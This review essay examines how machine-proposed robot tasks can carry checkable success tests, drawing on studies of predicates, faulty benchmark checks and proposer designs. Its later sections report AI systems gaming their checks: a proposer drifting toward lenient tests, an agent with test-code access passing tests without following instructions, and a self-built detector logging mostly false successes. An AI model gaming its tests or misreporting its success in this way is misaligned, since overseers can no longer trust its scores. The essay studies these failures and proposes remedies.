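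After an attempt, the simulator evaluates the predicates. A model that diagnoses failures receives the results and is told to trust them over anything it infers from images. If the robot's program crashes, the attempt counts as a failure even when the final scene looks right, though no specification mentions this condition. This makes sense for a system that collects code, but it would be wrong for one that collects recordings of movements, because the recorded movements may well have put the butter on the plate.

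### When no predicate fits

RATs doesn't require a predicate. If a task has one, the simulator's state determines whether the attempt succeeded. Otherwise, the judge uses either a custom check, which is a structured test for that task, or a visual judgement. Visual judgement loses the advantage of the format because a model, like RADAR's judge, looks at the result and decides whether it matches the sentence.

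The need for a fallback is easiest to see in MolmoSpaces, the second simulated world in which RATs plays, where tasks don't go through BDDL. The proposer suggested pulling a walkie-talkie closer on a bed in one task and lifting a brown sandal straight up in another. The log records both as successes. But "closer" is as general as AutoRT's "different location", since a millimetre would count, and "straight up" doesn't specify a height. A custom check could easily set a distance for either. The log includes the task sentence, the verdict and the number of retries but not the test, so a reader can't tell what distance counted as success.

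Zhang and colleagues don't report how many verdicts came from each kind of test, though they list heavy reliance on vision-language models for verification among the system's limitations. Recording the kind of test with each label would take almost no extra work. Someone training on the data could then keep all the labels that came from predicates and check a sample of the visual judgements. A stricter system could reject any task unless the proposer can write at least a custom check before the attempt.

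### Compiling "tidy the counter"

None of these formats has a field for everything that can go wrong with a household task. RoboPlayground's fixed form has no separate fields for tolerances or the time of the check, which end up in the code, and BDDL ignores unlisted objects. A schema for a kitchen robot could have separate fields for tolerances, the time of the check, and unlisted objects.

Suppose the proposer's photograph shows a kettle and a toaster against the wall. In front of them are a loaf in its bag, three scattered letters, a damp cloth and some crumbs. There is also an open bread bin, an empty letter tray and a rail by the sink. The proposer still suggests "tidy the counter", but now it has to fill in eight fields:

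| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objects | Loaf, letters 1 to 3, cloth, crumbs, toaster |
| Regions | Bread bin, letter tray, rail, work area (the front 40 cm of the counter) |
| Starting state | Loaf, letters, cloth and some crumbs in the work area; toaster by the wall |
| Goal | Loaf in the bin, all three letters in the tray, cloth on the rail, no crumbs in the work area, toaster by the wall |
| Tolerance | "In" means at least 75% inside the region's outline; crumbs may cover up to 1 cm² in total; the toaster may end up to 5 cm from where it began |
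| Time of check | 10 seconds after the arm has left the picture, and again 30 seconds later |
| Evidence | Pictures from two fixed cameras, before and after, and the gripper's own sensors |
| Unlisted objects | Each must end within 2 cm of where it began |

The *objects* field specifies what the task covers. A fourth letter under the loaf would be unlisted, so the robot could succeed without putting it in the tray. Listing every crumb separately would be tedious, so the schema treats crumbs as a single substance. *BEHAVIOR-1K* does the same with liquids and powders, because a goal about the juice from one particular bottle could become impossible once the robot had mixed it with juice from another.

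The *regions* field requires the proposer to say where things go. The proposer can only choose places that exist, so if there were no letter tray, it would have to pick somewhere else or withdraw the task. The field also rules out heaping things at the back of the counter, which would clear the work area but put nothing in its place.

A simulator can create any *starting state*, but a kitchen robot has to work with the counter as it is. For the robot, this field is therefore a condition for beginning the task. If someone has already put the letters away, the counter no longer matches the recorded starting state, and the robot should request a new proposal.

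The *goal* joins its conditions with "and", so a robot that puts everything away but leaves the crumbs fails. To reward partial progress, a proposer could make each condition a separate task with its own label. Ha and colleagues label each stretch of a recording with both the step and the larger task, so the same movement can serve as an example of both opening a mailbox and sending a package. Labeling the counter task this way would preserve good examples of putting letters in a tray, even from an attempt that failed overall.

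The *tolerance* field replaces the vague "tidy" with numbers. Another household might want a stricter limit for crumbs, but two judges who measure accurately against the same numbers will reach the same verdict.

The two *times of check* deal with letters that slide off the tray or a cloth that slips from the rail. They also mean that the success predicate needs more than the final state. If s₀ is the state before the attempt and s₁ and s₂ are the states at the two checks, then the attempt succeeds when

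G(s₀, s₁, s₂) = L(s₀, s₁) ∧ L(s₀, s₂) ∧ U(s₀, s₁) ∧ U(s₀, s₂) = 1,

where L is true if the listed objects meet the goal, U is true if the unlisted objects are close enough to where they started, and ∧ means "and". Both need s₀, because a judge can't tell from the final pictures alone whether the kettle or the toaster has moved.

The *evidence* field limits judges to information they all have, which excludes the robot's own report that it has finished. It also allows a third answer besides success and failure. If the bread bin's lid has fallen shut and neither camera shows the loaf, the judge should mark the episode as unusable instead of guessing.

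The proposer has to choose a default for unlisted objects. BDDL lets them end up anywhere, while the judge's prompt in *Tether* forbids the robot to disturb them. The second default is safer in a kitchen, but it can accidentally make a task impossible. The robot may have to move the toaster to reach the crumbs, so the toaster is listed with its own allowance for movement. The kettle isn't listed, but the rule covers only where it ends up, so the robot can move it aside and put it back. If a person picks up the kettle to make tea halfway through, the episode is unusable.

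A household that keeps its letters on the fridge would not call the result tidy. The schema can't prevent this disagreement, but it lets the owner see it before the robot starts and correct it by changing one entry. The completed schema should also stay with the recording. If the recording is labeled only "tidy the counter" in the training data, the policy will learn this one arrangement as the meaning of the phrase.

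### Without a simulator to ask

The tests in RATs and in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down* depend on facts that a camera can't measure directly, such as which surfaces are touching and the exact angle of a hinge. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this confines their data collection to simulation. They moved a trained policy to a real arm, where it carried unfamiliar objects from one bin to another in 76% of 50 trials, but they gathered no training data there. Zhang and colleagues also limited play to simulation, and the real robots in RATs used skills from that play.

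On a physical robot, somebody or something has to observe each condition in the goal. An overhead camera can easily show whether the letters are in the tray, and the position of the gripper's fingers usually shows whether it has let go. The loaf is harder to check because closing the bread bin hides it. A scale under the bin would help. The robot could also open the bin and look, as long as the schema specifies whether the lid should be open or closed afterwards. Google's grasping robots similarly checked a grasp by dropping the object.

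If the crumbs are the same colour as the counter, the cameras may not detect them at all. The proposer then has to drop either that condition or the task, because the judge might guess whether a condition was met if nobody can observe it.

RoboPlayground leaves out conditions that a camera could not verify, even though its simulator could check them. If the task is to build a tower with letters in alphabetical order, the software checks only the faces that a camera could see. It traces lines from the camera to five points on each face and counts the face as visible if at least three lines are unobstructed. To count as readable, a letter must also face within about 14° of the expected viewing direction and be rotated by no more than about 20°. Wang and colleagues chose these limits by trial and error to avoid both rejecting good towers and accepting doubtful ones.

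Measurement error makes a single cut-off risky. Suppose the cameras measure how far the kettle has moved with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the kettle has really moved 2.5 cm, the measurement will fall below the 2 cm limit about 16% of the time, and the judge will wrongly pass it. The schema could instead leave a gap, as *BEHAVIOR-1K* does between "open" and "closed", by passing anything under 1 cm, failing anything over 3 cm, and discarding the episodes in between. The chance of wrongly passing the same kettle then drops to about 0.1%. However, the system would discard about 84% of such episodes, so a gap works best when few attempts end near the limit.

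Even with good cameras, a vision-language model will probably have to decide whether the cloth is on the rail. It will sometimes be wrong, but a person could look at the rail and correct it. Lyu and colleagues found a large improvement when a judge worked from a written list of conditions, which suggests that models can use such a list well, at least on short tasks in simulated kitchens.

Software can't place real letters in a real tray, so a person would have to test the goal. They could arrange the counter as the schema describes, photograph it and confirm that the judge returns "yes". Then they could break one condition at a time, by leaving a letter out or moving the kettle, and confirm that the judge returns "no". This would take several minutes per task, far too long for a robot that proposes new tasks all night. But tasks share conditions, so a laboratory could test "in the letter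 tray" once, with the tray full, empty and partly filled, and then let the proposer use that condition in any task.

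## Whether a machine-written test matches the sentence

A proposer can fill in every field of a schema and still write the wrong test. Suppose the goal for the counter mentions only two of the three letters. Two judges applying this test would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both would pass a counter with a letter still on it. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the test with the sentence, or with a more trusted test of the same task.

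### Eighteen kitchen tasks

The most direct recent comparison comes from *SEES*, a system that makes a robot practise the steps it fails most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a success predicate for each step as a short Python function. The model's prompt contains the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and fixtures, and documentation for the functions that look up facts in the simulator. For a grasping step, the predicate calls a ready-made function that checks whether the robot is holding the object.

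The researchers compared these predicates with the official ones for 18 tasks in RoboCasa365, the simulated kitchens also used to compare judges. A robot policy made 50 attempts at each task, 900 in all, and both predicates checked every frame. An attempt counted as a success once a predicate had returned true three times in a row.

The two predicates agreed on 97.8% of frames and on the final result of 95.9% of attempts. On 13 of the tasks, they agreed about all 50 attempts. The disagreements, about 37 attempts, therefore all come from the other five tasks, where they make up about 15% of the attempts.

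The generated predicates were probably stricter than the official ones. They returned true on 96.4% of the frames that the official predicates count as successful. Balanced accuracy, the average of the agreement rates on successful and unsuccessful frames, was 98.2%, so agreement on unsuccessful frames must have been close to 100%.

All 18 tasks were short and well defined, and the simulator had documented functions for checking them. The prompt also named the relevant objects, so the model didn't have to decide what the task covered. Much of the difficulty with "tidy the counter" is making that decision. No simulator function checks whether a counter is tidy, and there is no official predicate to compare the model's test with. The result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can translate a clear sentence into code, but it doesn't show whether the model would choose a sensible meaning for an unclear one.

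### Mistakes in the official tests

People wrote the official predicates by hand and made mistakes. Lyu and colleagues had already found that RoboCasa365's checks often disagreed with human labels. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for the causes in 142 tasks from three benchmarks and found 61 distinct errors in 49 of them. Of the 18 errors in RoboCasa365, 17 let a robot pass without following the instruction. A straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as inside the cup, and fruit beside an overturned colander counted as in the colander.

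If the official predicates are usually too lenient, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right about some of the 37 disputed attempts. But the high agreement could also include errors that both predicates share. Song and colleagues traced many of RoboCasa365's errors to a few placement functions that check only contact and horizontal distance. If the generated predicates call the same functions, both would accept the straw, and the comparison would count that as agreement. A person could check by watching the attempts, but *SEES* doesn't report any human labels for them.

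### Tests for longer instructions

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) had people check tests for much longer tasks in *PARTNR*, a Meta benchmark in which a simulated robot and a person do household chores together. One instruction begins "Let's tidy up the family room. The toys go in the toy box." It then asks for the plants to go next to each other on the shelf.

The test for this task requires a toy fire truck and some toy food to be in the box before the plants go on the shelf. The room has two shelves, and the test accepts either one as long as the plants end up side by side. The test doesn't check for "tidy" beyond what the task's other sentences specify, so a room full of dirty cups could pass.

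When a language model wrote the tests without help, only half were correct. People then corrected the tests for 1,000 tasks. Giving the model the corrected test for a similar task as an example raised the share of correct tests to 92%. About 90% of the instructions were valid, so Chang and colleagues estimate that 83% of the generated tasks had both a valid instruction and a correct test. In a set of 100,000 tasks, that leaves about 17,000 with a faulty instruction or test. Current models would surely do better than 50% without help, but a verified example should still be useful because it shows the model which conventions to follow.

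### Validation programs for websites

Task success should be easier to check in software than in a kitchen, because a program can read the exact contents of a database. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used this advantage in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* to train web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. They built working copies of 149 websites and had a language model write 7,400 tasks, each with its own validation program.

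One task is to find the name and price of the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. The validation program runs the same search directly on the site's data. If the search fails, the task is invalid; otherwise, the result becomes the answer the judge checks for.

Four graduate students checked 30 examples, with two students assigned to each. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible as described, but only 76% of the judges correctly determined whether an agent had finished. With such a small sample, the true share of correct judges could be from about 60% to 90%. The students also sometimes disagreed (kappa 0.61).

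The most common fault came from resetting the database, which could fill the site with different random listings. The cheapest apartment was then no longer the one in the stored answer, although the test had been right when the model wrote it. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the validation program reliably exposed these errors. In *AnyTask* (2025), where a language model writes the code for simulated robot tasks, errors also often came from the reset function, which puts the objects back in place.

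Checking the schema's recorded starting state just before the attempt would protect a kitchen robot from the same problem.

### Five kinds of faulty test

A test that runs and that a robot could pass may still check for the wrong thing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of coding agents in robotics, describes the Planetarium benchmark, in which GPT-4o, an older model, translated task descriptions into the planning language PDDL. Of the resulting problems, 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% matched their descriptions.

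Most mismatches between a sentence and its test belong to one of five kinds. Suppose the task is "Pick up the three letters and put them in the tray":

| Fault | Small example | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| True at the start | The letters are already in the tray | Run the predicate before the robot moves; it should return false |
| Unreachable | The letters must lie flat, but the tray is too small | Put the objects in the goal position and let them settle; the predicate should return true |
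| Satisfied by accident | The robot knocks the letters off a shelf and they land in the tray | Run the predicate on recordings of other tasks; it should almost never return true |
| Too narrow | The addresses must face up, though the sentence doesn't require it | Have a model that hasn't seen the predicate describe several valid results; all should pass |
| Covers half the sentence | The predicate checks only one letter | Undo one part of the goal at a time; the predicate should return false each time |

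All five kinds occur in tests that people wrote. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks. In one kitchen simulator, a robot had to move something from one counter to another, but the software could choose the same counter for both, which made the task complete before the robot moved. *SEES* avoids this by discarding any starting state in which its predicate is already true. A real robot can make the same check with one extra call to its judge, using a photograph taken just before the attempt.

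Unreachable goals are harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues found a task telling the robot to put the remaining objects in a drawer when no objects were left. The task is either impossible or already finished, depending on how the code treats an empty list. RoboPlayground tests the goal arrangement, but this catches only arrangements that can't exist.

Aggarwal and Welleck's system in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) uses coding agents to build simulations and tasks, and it requires a demonstration that each action in a task is physically possible. The demonstrations can use artificial forces. In a whiteboard task, for example, a simulated hand holds a marker while an artificial force pulls off the cap. This doesn't show that a robot could do the whole task. The three leading models in the study failed all 25 of the main test tasks, but those failures can't show whether a task is impossible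 or merely hard. *PARTNR* had people try the tasks in the simulator and removed any that they couldn't finish in six tries, which is a slower but more convincing check.

The clearest accident involves a robot that was supposed to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A version of the policy modified to run faster knocked the bottle off the table instead, and it rolled into the area that counted as the bin. Chen and colleagues added a requirement that the gripper be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. The faster version's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy stayed at 24% and moved into the lead. (One could also say that the old test ignored the words "pick up", so the kinds overlap.)

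Other accidental successes last only a moment. In one task that Song and colleagues examined, three badly stacked blocks passed the test but were falling within 60 milliseconds. Their repaired tests require the conditions to hold for one second.

Tests that are too narrow penalise robots for valid solutions. Chen and colleagues describe a task in which the robot puts a shoe on a mat, but the test also required the toe to point in a direction the instruction never mentioned. When they accepted both directions, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%. Song and colleagues found a test that rejected the digit 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same either way up. Such faults can cause a large share of a capable robot's failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, of 413 failed attempts by one strong agent, 79 came from a requirement missing from the instruction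 and 19 from a test that contradicted the instruction.

A test that checks only part of the sentence can be very easy to pass. For "shake bottle", one benchmark reported success once the robot had lifted the bottle three centimetres, even if it hadn't shaken it. A correct test has to use the whole episode, as it would for carrying soup without spilling it.

### An automatic search for counterexamples

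Song and colleagues automated the search for situations like these. A language-model agent reads the instruction and writes down what must be true when the task is done. It separately reads the code and writes down what the test accepts. Where the two descriptions differ, it proposes situations in which the test should give the wrong answer, builds them in the simulator, and runs the test.

Another model reviews pictures of the result, without seeing the code, and decides whether the test was wrong and whether a robot could have produced the situation. The agent proposed 568 situations and correctly predicted the test's answer in 183, but the reviewer rejected about two-thirds of those. Some existed only because the agent had moved an object artificially. Two people later confirmed all 61 of the final errors.

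The search costs 78 cents and takes 18 minutes per task on average. Checking 100 proposals would cost $78 and take 30 hours, or less time if several searches ran at once. The search can miss errors the agent doesn't look for, so the 49 faulty tasks are a minimum.

The researchers also repaired the tests and re-scored existing robot policies with them. This changed up to 9.1% of a policy's results but left the rankings the same on all three benchmarks. The effect on single tasks could be much larger. One policy's success rate at ringing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the old test had counted attempts in which the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. That error has little effect on a benchmark average over 50 tasks, but a robot that trained on its own attempts, as scored by the old test, would learn to stop above the bell instead of ringing it.

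The same search should work on model-written tests, as long as the sentence is clear. If the sentence is vague, such as "tidy the counter", the agent's description of what must be true is only another interpretation, so a mismatch between that description and the test doesn't show that the test is wrong.

### When the proposer benefits from an easy test

If one model writes both the task and the test, it can misread its own sentence in the same way twice. Using separate sessions of the same model may not help much. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, six agents each check a different aspect of every task, including whether the test would accept a cup placed over a ball when the ball should be in the cup. But the agents that write and check the tasks all run on Claude Opus 5.5, so they may miss the same errors.

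A proposer that benefits when the robot succeeds could improve its results by writing easier tests, even without any intent to do so. Suppose half of its tests are strict, with a 20% success rate, and half are lenient, with a 60% success rate. If the system keeps the successful tasks as examples for the next round of proposals, three-quarters of those examples will have lenient tests. If the proposer imitates that mix, the ratio of lenient to strict tests triples each round, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. After three rounds, the overall success rate has risen from 40% to 59% without any improvement in the robot's skills.

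*SEES* is less exposed to this because the model that writes the predicates doesn't choose the tasks and isn't rewarded for being lenient. The survey describes another study, of 16 simulated tasks whose tests disagreed with their instructions. An agent that had learned with access to the test code succeeded in 51.6% of episodes, compared with 27.8% for one that had learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. When the researchers re-scored the same episodes with tests that matched the instructions, the rates were 45.0% and 47.2%. Access to the code helped the agent pass the tests but didn't make it any better at following the instructions. A proposer that writes the tests has even more control over the score than an agent that only has access to them.

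The survey also describes an agent that had to build its own success detector, which it calibrated on 16 episodes. The detector then reported 699 successes, 91% of them false. Because the agent stored these results as facts, it scored only 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

The usual remedy is to measure progress on tasks someone else specified. The proposer can then write any tests for practice, because easy ones won't raise the final score. *SEES* trains on generated predicates but scores complete chores with the benchmark's own predicates. On 16 chores it never practised, success rose from 3.5% to 6.1% with one robot policy and from 6.0% to 7.1% with another. The gains are small, but lenient generated tests can't explain them.

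Chae and colleagues likewise tested their agents on websites they had left out of training. One small model's success rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9%. The faulty judges evidently didn't prevent it from learning, although the result doesn't show how much better it would have done with correct ones.

A separate set of tasks can't identify the bad labels in the training data, and it doesn't measure new skills that nobody thought to test. The survey therefore recommends also having people write tests for a sample of the generated tasks, working only from the sentence that describes each task. The laboratory can then apply their tests and the model's to the same recordings. If 10 out of 100 sampled tests are wrong, the error rate for all the tasks is probably between about 5% and 17%.

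For a task such as tidying, two people should each write a test independently. If their tests differ from each other as much as they differ from the model's, the problem is the wording of the task, and correcting the model's code won't fix it.

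## What strict criteria cost in variety and interest

The main objection to checkable criteria is that a proposer required to supply a success test can avoid most faulty tests by proposing only tasks that are easy to test. A robot could then spend every night moving mugs in and out of the sink, collect perfect labels, and never learn to wipe a counter.

Suppose a proposer suggests 70 placement tasks and 30 others, such as wiping and folding. A strict form accepts 90% of the placements and 30% of the others. The robot still has 72 tasks to practise, but the share of other tasks has fallen from 30% to 12.5%. If the proposer uses the accepted tasks as examples for its next list, that share will keep falling.

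These figures are invented. Several published comparisons bear on the objection, though most of them compare something other than strict and loose criteria.

### Templates and free proposals

Ahn and colleagues tested a version of AutoRT's task proposer that used a template to pair a random verb with an object in the camera image. It produced nonsense such as "open keyboard", and 39 of its 75 proposals (52%) were feasible, compared with 62 (83%) of the language model's unguided proposals. Giving the language model guidance such as "collect gardening tasks" raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%, and 77% of the guided proposals were feasible.

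The free proposals also scored higher on language diversity than older task lists. The researchers converted each instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between vectors. The hand-written task list for RT-1 scored 1.073. AutoRT scored 1.100 with one model describing the scene and 1.137 with another, a larger gap than the one between RT-1's list and the lower AutoRT score. The second model mentioned colours more often, so some of the extra diversity may come from phrases like "the blue and yellow object", which don't require the robot to move differently.

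The comparison shows that a language model is better than a random verb at finding possible tasks. It doesn't show what AutoRT would have lost by requiring a success test, because none of the results measure how definite the tasks were. The rigid template's "place toy" doesn't specify where the toy should go, while the free prompt produced "Put the pear into the cup".

AutoRT's filter gives a better idea of what strict criteria can exclude, although it didn't check for clear goals. In a sample of 259 proposals from 64 scenes, 31 were unsafe or infeasible, and the filter caught 17 of them. The 14 it missed all came from the prompt for human operators, which pushed for variety, and the operators rejected them. The filter also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, or 12%. Ahn and colleagues consider this the less serious kind of error, but they don't describe the 28 tasks, so readers can't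 tell whether the filter rejected unusual tasks more often.

The more varied recordings weren't always the most useful for training. The older RT-1 policy failed all 24 attempts to pick objects up from different heights. After further training on all of AutoRT's data, it succeeded three times, but after training on only the human operators' recordings, it failed all 24 again. RT-1 may have learned something from the dull picking tasks that it didn't learn from the creative ones, although three successes are weak evidence and there were far more picking recordings. Variety also means fewer attempts per instruction. AutoRT averaged about 12, and the AutoRT paper says that such sparse data is harder to learn from.

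### Choosing among testable tasks

RATs, the simulated robot that plays before anyone gives it a job, has a formula for choosing between proposals. Zhang and colleagues multiply a task's novelty by its learnability:

score = N × F

For each object-skill pair that the task needs, the system counts the earlier attempts, n, and calculates 1/√(n + 1). N is the average of these values. A pair the robot has never tried gets a value of 1, and one it has tried three times gets 0.5.

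The learnability term is F = 4r(1 − r), where r is the estimated success rate of the skills involved. F is zero if the robot always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 1 when it succeeds half the time. For skills with a track record, the system sets r to the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, so one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable.

The log of the fifteenth round of play in MolmoSpaces shows five candidates:

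| Candidate | r | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the brown tissue box | 0.1933 | 0.6236 | Chosen |
| Push the top drawer closed | 0.9 | 0.36 | Not chosen |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.9 | 0.36 | Not chosen |
| Put the black cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 | Not chosen |
| Pick up the black cloth | – | 0 | Vetoed |

All four ranked candidates had a novelty of 1. The ranking can also include a bonus for retrying an earlier task and a penalty for resembling a recent failure, but both were zero here, so only learnability affected the ranking. The robot's lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses, or 42%, but the Wilson lower bound for so few uses is 19%. That gives a learnability score of 4 × 0.1933 × 0.8067, or about 0.62.

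The robot then failed all four attempts to lift the tissue box. The failures showed that it wasn't centring its grasp, and the system proposed new code to correct this.

The system vetoed picking up the cloth because the simulated world, as configured, didn't support it. "Pick up the black cloth" is as clear as "lift the brown tissue box", so the wording wasn't the problem. (Oddly, putting the same cloth in a drawer stayed on the list, though the robot would have had to pick it up first.)

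Choosing tasks this way improved the overall success rate on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave the skills from 50 rounds of play to a simpler robot-programming agent and tested it on 60 tasks it hadn't practised. It succeeded in 32.3% of trials with skills from play on chosen tasks, 24.7% with skills from random play, and 23.2% with no play. The advantage over random play came almost entirely from the test's object category, where the rates were 49% and 24%. In the spatial category, random play did better, with 26% against 21%.

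The result shows that a system can choose well or badly among testable tasks, but not whether testable tasks are better practice than loose ones, because both kinds of play used the same simulator. Even well-chosen play can be lopsided. In a 50-round run in MolmoSpaces, the proposals covered seven kinds of interaction and more than 30 kinds of object, but most involved pulling or lifting.

The formula should include difficulty because robots still fail at most things. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a simulated robot without special training, averaged 22.48% across 42 tasks and still beat every trained policy in the comparison. An interesting task that is far beyond the robot's abilities will produce few successes to imitate.

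Strict criteria would also help with a weakness in the formula, which can't distinguish a task of medium difficulty from one with meaningless labels. If a task is so vague that the judge is in effect flipping a coin, the recorded success rate will be about 50% whatever the robot does. F will then be close to 1, and the system will treat the task as ideal practice until its novelty wears off.

### Tasks built from a grammar

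*Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery* (Yu and Liu, 2026) describes FOSA, a system that builds every task from a fixed grammar. A task has entities, a starting state, a goal, types of action, numerical settings and constraints. A program assembles these in up to ten edits, and software blocks any edit that the robot or the simulator can't support. The program can stop only when the description contains everything needed to run the task, including a success predicate.

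For a four-legged robot, the program might add a ramp, make it slippery, set the slope to 20°, and require the robot to walk at a given speed. A language model then turns the description into simulation code. It can also suggest edits, but it doesn't decide which tasks to keep. That depends on what happens when FOSA trains a policy on the task. With J₀ as the success rate before training and J as the rate afterwards, the main part of a task's score is

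F = 4J(1 − J) × (J − J₀)/J,

or zero if training didn't help. A task that goes from 0% to 50% scores 1. A task with coin-flip labels would start and finish near 50% and score about zero, so FOSA largely avoids the weakness in RATs' formula.

Yu and Liu compared this with several other ways of choosing tasks, including a language model that proposed each task in ordinary words after seeing the results of the last 20. With each method, they trained policies for 256 tasks on each of four simulated robots: a small vehicle, a hand, a quadruped and a humanoid. They then combined each method's policies into one policy per robot and tested these on 16 new tasks, four for each robot.

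| Method | Average reward on new tasks (scaled) |
|---|---|
| FOSA | 0.83 |
| FOSA's grammar, with a language model guiding the edits | 0.74 |
| Tree search through the grammar, no language model | 0.63 |
| Language model proposing tasks in words | 0.46 |
| Tree search through the grammar, with a language model | 0.43 |

On a real vehicle and a real quadruped, FOSA's policies succeeded in 18 of 48 trials, while policies from the language model's proposals succeeded in 6. Yu and Liu also report that FOSA had the best overall profile on measures of diversity, efficiency and difficulty for all four robots, so at least in this study, a strict format didn't produce a dull set of tasks.

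But the language model could only choose from the simulator's registered task types, so its tasks had to be testable too. The two tree searches used the same grammar but performed very differently, so the grammar alone can't explain FOSA's lead. Learning from the robot's own results probably mattered more. The language model was Gemma-4-31B, and a stronger one might have proposed better tasks.

The grammar gives every finished task exactly one goal statement, so a task can't directly require both the letters in the tray and the cloth on the rail. Tasks also can't use an object, action or goal that isn't in the library, and nothing in the published examples could express "tidy" or "attractive". The scoring method rules out practice on real hardware because it needs 200 million simulated steps per task.

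On the other hand, some dull-sounding tasks were informative. The simulated hand never turned a simple cube to a new orientation, but it turned a ball of similar size in more than half of the tasks. A reader would probably find the two instructions equally boring. The variety that matters for learning may be in the physics, and a precise test doesn't reduce that variety.

### Judging what is interesting

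A count of new combinations is a crude measure of interest. A robot could practise kicking a ball into a goal forever, because each slightly different position would count as new. *OMNI* (2023) instead uses a model trained on human writing to predict which tasks people would find interesting. The paper argues that "interestingness" is difficult to define, let alone measure. Agents trained with this method did better than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or only for learning progress.

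In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model also invents the simulated world. It receives examples of tasks that earlier agents solved or failed, then proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Given another prompt, a model writes code for the world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. A model then compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, and a success detector decides whether the robot has learned it.

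Faldor and colleagues' system shows one way that strictness can favour simple tasks. If the code for a task still doesn't compile after five attempts at repair, the system drops the task and requests another, which may be simpler. It might therefore lose an interesting idea because the physics was hard to program. Compilation acts as a test of interest if complicated ideas fail more often, though the researchers don't treat it as one.

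"Interesting" is at least as vague as "neat", and two models could easily rate the same task differently. But misjudging whether a task is interesting does less harm than misjudging whether it is done. It wastes some practice time or loses a good task, but it doesn't attach a false success label to a recording. A system can therefore choose tasks by a loose standard while still applying strict criteria for when they are done.

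### Which tasks disappear, and why

Strict forms tend to drop four kinds of household task, for different reasons:

| Kind of task | Wording | Sensing | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping | Needs a limit for what may remain | **Main obstacle:** cameras miss thin films and matching colours | Can score a simple spill |
| Arranging for looks | **Main obstacle:** no agreed standard | Positions are easy to see | Positions are known exactly |
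| Folding neatly | Needs a tolerance for the edges | Inner layers are hidden | **Main obstacle:** cloth is often unsupported |
| Open exploration | **Main obstacle:** no result to aim for | Little difficulty | Little difficulty |

Wiping is easier to specify than it looks. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent on a spill-wiping task in RoboSuite, another simulator, and it succeeded in all 50 trials with or without skills from play. In a real kitchen no program tracks where the liquid is, so a laboratory could check the result by dyeing the spill a visible colour, or by wiping the surface afterwards with a white cloth and photographing the cloth.

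Better sensors wouldn't help with arranging plants "for better aesthetic appeal". The proposer can substitute something measurable, such as an evenly spaced row, but then the robot practises making rows. That may be good practice in moving plants, but the recording shouldn't be labelled "attractive".

A proposer could define a successful fold by requiring the towel's edges to line up within a centimetre. The problem in simulation is the cloth itself, as with the veto in MolmoSpaces. BEHAVIOR-1K has predicates for "folded" and "unfolded", so switching simulators can make some of these tasks possible again.

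During play, the RATs proposer wrote "I want to see what happens when I lift the toothpaste tube". The robot's fingers closed above the thin tube, and the system recorded a failure. The attempt did fail as a lifting task, but any result would have answered the question of what happens. Treating an exploratory proposal as a pass-or-fail task is sensible for a system meant to produce working code, but it leaves no room for unexpected findings.

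### Making a loose idea precise

One way to keep unusual tasks is to let the proposer write freely, then refine the proposal before the robot moves. The refined sentence can be quite ordinary. *DROM* (2026), which describes a system for planning and carrying out manipulation tasks, uses the test instruction "tidy up the workspace by storing all objects in the drawer". The last six words specify most of what "tidy" leaves undefined. When the steps can be done in several orders, the benchmark accepts any of the listed plans, so a task can have a definite result without prescribing how the robot achieves it.

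*FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repairs proposals in two stages. A model first checks whether the scene makes sense for the task, for instance whether the robot can reach the target, and changes the scene or the instruction if it doesn't. The system then runs the task in simulation and adjusts the robot's settings when an attempt fails. Wei and colleagues report that failed executions fell substantially while the tasks stayed diverse. The method repairs feasibility but assumes that each instruction already has a definite meaning.

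They look for a repair that makes a task feasible while limiting how far its meaning can move from the original. That limit is worth borrowing, because without it a refiner asked to make "arrange the plants attractively" testable could return "put the mug in the sink".

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGene*, provide the best numbers on refinement. Their system (unrelated to RATs, despite the shared surname) first selects the scenes, objects and skills that it has used least. A language model drafts a task from these, three other prompts criticise it for feasibility, novelty and obedience to the constraints, and a final one rewrites it. Lessons from human operators feed into later rewrites. The researchers compared 900 tasks from each source:

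| Source of the tasks | Clarity (0 to 1) | Share of 118 skills used | Success when a person steered the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.55 | 48% | 48% |
| People | 0.96 | 18% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 25% | 68% |
| RoboGene, using GPT-4o | 0.99 | 92% | 99% |

Clarity and variety rose together here, so a system doesn't have to trade one for the other. The tasks people proposed were clear but covered the fewest skills, apparently because people tend to fall back out of habit on instructions like "pick the apple", since no success test required them to keep their tasks so narrow.

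"Clarity" in this table means whether human raters and Claude Opus 5 found the wording clear, not whether two judges would agree on the outcome. RoboGene's task format has no field for a success test. People steered the robots during data collection and could fill in whatever the task description left out. A designer could still add a success test to what the critics check.

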